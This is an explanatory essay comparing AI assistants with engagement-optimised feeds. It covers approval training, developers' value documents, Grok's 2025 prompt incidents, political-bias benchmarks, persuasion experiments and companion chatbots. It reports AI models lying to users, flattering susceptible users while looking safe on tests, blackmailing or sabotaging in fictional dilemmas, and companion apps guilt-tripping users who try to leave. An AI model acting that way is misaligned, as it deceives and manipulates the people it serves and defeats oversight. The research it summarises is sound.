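- **Adding safety examples to the training data** did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training** often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

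Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for results up to ten steps ahead. Russell's argument suggests this should make manipulation worse, but it made little difference compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to increase the effect. Still, this experiment offers little support for the idea that longer planning makes chatbots more manipulative.

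The simulated users' ratings depended on how the researchers set them up, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough to produce the effect. They also cite a study with human evaluators by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on ratings led models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

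### How far the comparison with feeds goes

Optimizing for approval and optimizing for time spent can reward opposite behavior. An assistant that fixes a spreadsheet in one reply earns a thumbs-up and ends the conversation, while a feed that satisfied someone that quickly would lose viewing time. Approval is therefore a better proxy for usefulness than time spent on many practical tasks. It works less well for personal advice, because the user may not learn for months whether the advice was good.

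It also matters who gives the rating. A model usually has no information about an individual paid rater, so it can learn what pleases raters in general but can't adapt to one rater's weaknesses. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and an assistant with a memory keeps some of it. Training on users' ratings therefore resembles a personalised feed more than training on paid raters' judgements does.

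Most ratings also concern a single answer, so this kind of training rewards flattering users as they are now but doesn't directly reward making them easier to please later. That would change if developers began rewarding assistants for how often people came back. An assistant would also have more ways to influence people than a feed does, because it can write whatever would influence a particular person, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.

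Developers do train against flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it, and the company reversed its flattering update in days, while Facebook took three years to stop rewarding the anger emoji. But a chatbot that flatters everyone is easy to notice. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could miss flattery aimed at a few susceptible users, even if they test for sycophancy.

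How a company makes money affects how much it gains from long conversations. A service that sells advertising can show more ads the longer people stay. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched from optimising clicks to optimising viewing time around 2011–2012, while it was working to make its advertising profitable. A company that sold advertising in its chatbot would have a similar reason to prolong conversations, and a further reason to influence what people buy.

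A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes of use as for ten hours, and long conversations cost the company more to run. This weakens the company's incentive to prolong use, but it still has an incentive to make users like the system, since people cancel services they don't enjoy. Subscription services can also still encourage longer use. Netflix, for example, starts the next episode automatically.

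## Who chooses the values of AI assistants, and do they change what users think?

Developers set an AI assistant's default values through the text and ratings they train it on, the documents they write about its behaviour and the instructions they add to each conversation. In large experiments, assistants told to persuade have changed people's political opinions. Researchers know much less about how assistants affect opinions without such instructions.

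### Where the values enter

A language model first learns to continue existing text, and it picks up attitudes and expectations from that text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude. They put an older Claude model into fictional scenarios where an AI could sabotage people's work to reach its goal. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They attribute this to the model reverting to what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines.

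Next, human raters reward the answers they like. This can teach a model to flatter, and the raters' politics could influence the model in the same way.

Developers also write documents describing how the assistant should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. In one of the methods Kutasov and colleagues tested, a model drafts an answer, checks it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit. The rewritten answers then become training examples.

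The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions. Editing a system prompt is much faster than retraining a model, so OpenAI changed the prompt first when ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025.

X has published the weights in its ranking algorithm, but nobody can look up an assistant's values in the same way, because traits like fairness or caution are spread across billions of parameters. A company's constitution for its assistant is therefore evidence of what the company intends, much like Facebook's statement that it wanted "meaningful social interactions". Finding out how the assistant behaves requires testing it.

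### Two companies on affirmative action

Affirmative action means favouring groups that have faced discrimination, for example in university admissions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives two acceptable answers to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant says it has no opinions on the subject and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it summarises the arguments of supporters and critics, then asks what the user thinks.

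Anthropic's document has general guidance on politics instead of a model answer to this question. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to offer balanced information, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. The word "unsolicited" leaves open what Claude should do when someone asks what it believes, but the comparison with professionals suggests that it should still usually decline to say.

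The companies also describe balance differently. OpenAI wants the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. Anthropic says in a 2026 post on elections that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". If 70% of a country opposed affirmative action, OpenAI's rule could give opponents' arguments more space, while Anthropic's would not. In practice the difference may be small, since OpenAI's sample answers give the two sides similar space.

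Neither company is neutral about everything. OpenAI says its assistant should generally take no stance on questions such as euthanasia, but should say clearly that practices such as slavery and genocide are wrong. Few people would object to those choices, but someone also has to decide how the assistant should treat questions about farm animals or the rights of transgender people, and many users will think one side is as obviously right as opposition to slavery. OpenAI acknowledges that its principle may be controversial for this reason.

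Both companies let businesses change the defaults within limits, so a debating club, for example, could use either company's model to argue one side. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't allow outside customisation to introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

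In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He describes it as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character.

### How far written values carry into behaviour

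Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to follow Anthropic's constitution. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

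Another kind of training used examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on the dilemmas themselves, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a wider test of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

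These are large effects, and the advice result suggests that a model can apply principles it learned in one setting to a quite different one. But 19% is still a high rate of blackmail, and a model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes from Anthropic's experience that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments by Kutasov's team, which show that some methods generalise much better than others.

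None of these tests concerned political balance, but *SpecEval* (2025) comes closer. It used language models to judge how well 16 models followed their developers' written rules. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but its GPT-4.1 scored below its 79% average on avoiding political manipulation. A model can therefore follow some of its developer's rules on politics better than others.

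The documents can still matter a great deal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on texts discussing a written specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts discussed. Examples don't explain why a response is good, and the document seems to help supply the reasons.

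### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said a new employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk had promoted similar claims himself. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews and began publishing the prompts. It did not name the person responsible, so outsiders can't check the explanation. Even if the explanation is accurate, one person was able to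 insert a political message into conversations across the platform.

The July episode followed deliberate changes by xAI. Musk had complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media, and xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code update, separate from the underlying model, that was active for 16 hours and made Grok too likely to echo extremist posts by users. Among other things, the faulty instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people. Even if the underlying model was not at fault, xAI was responsible for these instructions.

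A few days later, people noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects like Israel and Gaza. xAI said that nobody had told it to do this, and that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and was made by xAI, so it looked for the company's or Musk's view. If so, an owner's opinions can affect an assistant's answers without any instruction to follow them.

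The New York Times tested how successive prompts changed Grok's answers to 41 political questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The choices of Grok's owner affected its answers, but did not move all of them in the direction he seemed to want.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

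On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

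The order applies to what the government buys, so a company can still sell a partisan assistant to the public. Vendors can demonstrate compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and agencies must avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the White House budget office had to issue guidance by 20 November. It published the guidance on 11 December. In it, the office asks agencies to write the principles into contracts and collect documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. The office also requires a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

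The guidance relies mainly on documentation and sets no numerical limit on political slant. That is sensible because, as Axios notes, there is no consensus on what counts as political bias in AI. But it leaves officials a lot of discretion, and the order is not even-handed. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and no counterpart from the right. A vendor could reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias.

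Axios reported that, before Trump signed the order, companies had already begun adjusting their policies in response to Republican complaints. Anthropic published its own test of political even-handedness a week before the guidance was due. Fortune (2025) linked the publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is consistent with that link, though Anthropic also had commercial reasons to seem fair to customers of both parties.

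### Measuring political slant

Many early studies gave chatbots a political questionnaire and made them choose "agree" or "disagree", which can greatly exaggerate a slant. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of giving the left-leaning answer to each of 60 statements. It will score 60 out of 60 for the left if researchers record only its most likely answer to each statement, but it will average 33 if they sample its answers at random. If they let it write freely, it may set out both sides of every question.

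Röttger and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 with the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire of 62 statements. Models' answers changed depending on how the researchers forced them to choose, and changed again when the models could respond freely. Few people use an assistant to fill in questionnaires. They ask it to explain a policy or help with an essay, so for a later benchmark called IssueBench, Röttger's team collected the ways real users ask for writing help and combined them with 212 political issues. On some of those issues, all ten models they tested were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'.

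Westwood, Grimmer and Hall took another approach in 2025, asking roughly 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. On average, the participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats often saw a slant too, so the result probably doesn't just reflect Republican resentment. The perceived slant shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

A model that users perceive as slanted may still be fair. Axios also cites studies in which models that stick to the facts seem biased because the facts favour one side of a dispute.

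Anthropic uses a narrower test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as essays defending a Democratic policy and the Republican alternative. The November 2025 version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Another AI model judges whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged, and also records whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and ahead of GPT-5 and Llama 4. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones.

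Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main judge, so readers have reason to doubt the ranking. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition. A user who asks for a speech supporting one party and gets a polite summary of the debate can fairly complain if the assistant writes a rousing speech for the other party.

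The paired test also doesn't measure how strong the arguments on each side are. Two equally polished essays could leave readers thinking the evidence is evenly divided when it isn't.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging answers by "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the share should be the same on both sides. If 90% of the left and 50% of the right approve of one answer, and 70% of each approve of another, the second is more neutral, even though average approval is the same. Community Notes similarly rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

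Stray argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because it is easy to deceive people with a selection of true facts. He is right, but approval isn't enough either, because a false answer that flattered both sides equally could score well. His test therefore needs a separate check of the facts. Someone also has to decide what the sides are, which is easier in a country with two main parties than in one with eight.

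### Conversations designed to persuade

The largest study of persuasion by chatbots is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told most of the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes. The researchers then compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

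Giving the model a basic instruction to persuade moved opinion by about 8 points. Telling it to fill its argument with facts and information raised that to nearly 11. The strongest combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background and opinions added less than a point, which is some reassurance to people who fear that chatbots persuade mainly by knowing their users.

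The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. About 30% of the most persuasive system's claims were inaccurate, compared with about 19% across the study. This doesn't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. The models may have run out of accurate facts when producing so many claims.

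After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an 8-point shift would have shrunk to about 3 points. This persistence suggests that participants weren't merely being polite to the chatbot. But they had been paid to discuss politics, and they gave the discussion more attention than most people would give an unsolicited argument.

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects on choices between candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. An assistant arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were closer to 10 points. The 3.9-point shift is several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement, but that comparison relies on estimates from earlier elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion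 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models directly with standard campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, notes that telling people a machine wrote an argument can make it less persuasive but does not remove its persuasive effect.

### Influence without an argument

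An assistant can also affect opinions while helping with something else. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one answer. These people were more likely to argue for that answer in the post, and their own opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way.

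In two experiments with nearly 2,600 participants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the finding to issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Most participants did not notice the bias in the suggestions, and the suggestions shifted attitudes even when the researchers warned people about it. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested sentence have endorsed it and may come to see the thought as their own.

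In these experiments, the researchers introduced the bias on purpose. A study by Potter and colleagues came closer to testing how commercial models behave by default. In 2024, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with models that had no instruction to persuade them. Support shifted towards Joe Biden, then the Democratic candidate, widening his lead among participants from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models favoured his policies when asked, so their slant could explain the shift. But the study is small, the models are old, and participants gave their second answers minutes after the conversation.

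Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer but more reassuring. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to find information relevant to their choice around the 2024 general election. In the institute's experiments, people who researched political subjects with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the web, and were no more likely to believe false claims. But these results concern knowledge, and an assistant that gives people only true facts can still steer them by which facts it includes.

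OpenAI also checked real conversations, and in October 2025 it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share must be higher among answers about politics. At a rate of 0.01%, a billion answers would include 100,000 with signs of bias.

None of this establishes how months of ordinary use affect someone's politics. The cleanest test would randomly assign users to assistants with slightly different political slants and track their opinions for a year. But to run it, a company would have to slant its assistants politically, which is what people fear. A more acceptable test would compare users who get an assistant's usual political answers with users it refers to other sources.

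### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character, and users often return to the same one for months. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Parents worry mostly about the personal influence these chatbots have on their children. Several families have sued developers over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged dependence or failed to respond properly to a child in danger.

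In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they handle these risks. The commission asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In November, Character.AI, the best-known companion service, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

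California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

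The reminder is probably the weakest part. TikTok's prompt after an hour had little effect, and a child could talk to an AI companion for nearly three hours before seeing this reminder. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that provision.

De Freitas and colleagues found that some AI companions discourage people from leaving. They examined 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

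The multiple makes the effect seem larger than it is, because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app. A system that treated the extra messages as a sign of satisfaction would learn the wrong behavior, as it would from angry replies on X. The participants were adults, so the study cannot show whether teenagers find it harder to leave. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

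General-purpose assistants can become companions too. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant should not escalate emotional closeness or undermine users' relationships with other people. If a lonely user says she might stop talking to her friends, an assistant following these rules would sympathise and suggest telling them how she feels. OpenAI added guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Such rules are useful commitments, but checking whether the assistant follows them in a months-long conversation would require an audit like De Freitas's.

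### Where the comparison with feeds fails

An assistant writes each reply, so it can respond to a reader's objections as they come up, which a feed of existing posts cannot do. In Hackenburg's experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were about 40% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

Users usually start the exchange with an AI assistant, so someone who asks for help with a tax form will not normally get an opinion on immigration. A feed, by contrast, can show a political post to someone who opened the app to see holiday photos. This difference limits how often an assistant's slant matters, although May's version of Grok showed that the limit depends on the assistant's instructions. People may also trust an answer more because they asked for it.

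Users can ask an assistant why it said something, request the other side's best argument or tell it to check a source, none of which they can do with a feed. But the model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. OpenAI also allows businesses to keep their instructions to the assistant confidential, as long as the assistant doesn't mislead users about them.

Millions of accounts write the posts in a feed, and their errors and biases partly offset one another. But one AI model may answer over a billion people, and the same slant can recur in all its conversations on a subject. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations" in ways that are harder to correct. Suppose 100 million people ask the same assistant about a policy. If its slant changes the minds of one in a thousand, it moves 100,000 people in the same direction.

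Conversations with AI assistants are private, so nobody else sees a misleading answer, whereas opponents can reply to a false post that spreads on X and volunteers can attach a note. Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, which is easier than reconstructing a personalised feed, but their test accounts lack the memories and long conversations that shape the answers real users get. For now, only the companies can check real users' answers on a large scale.
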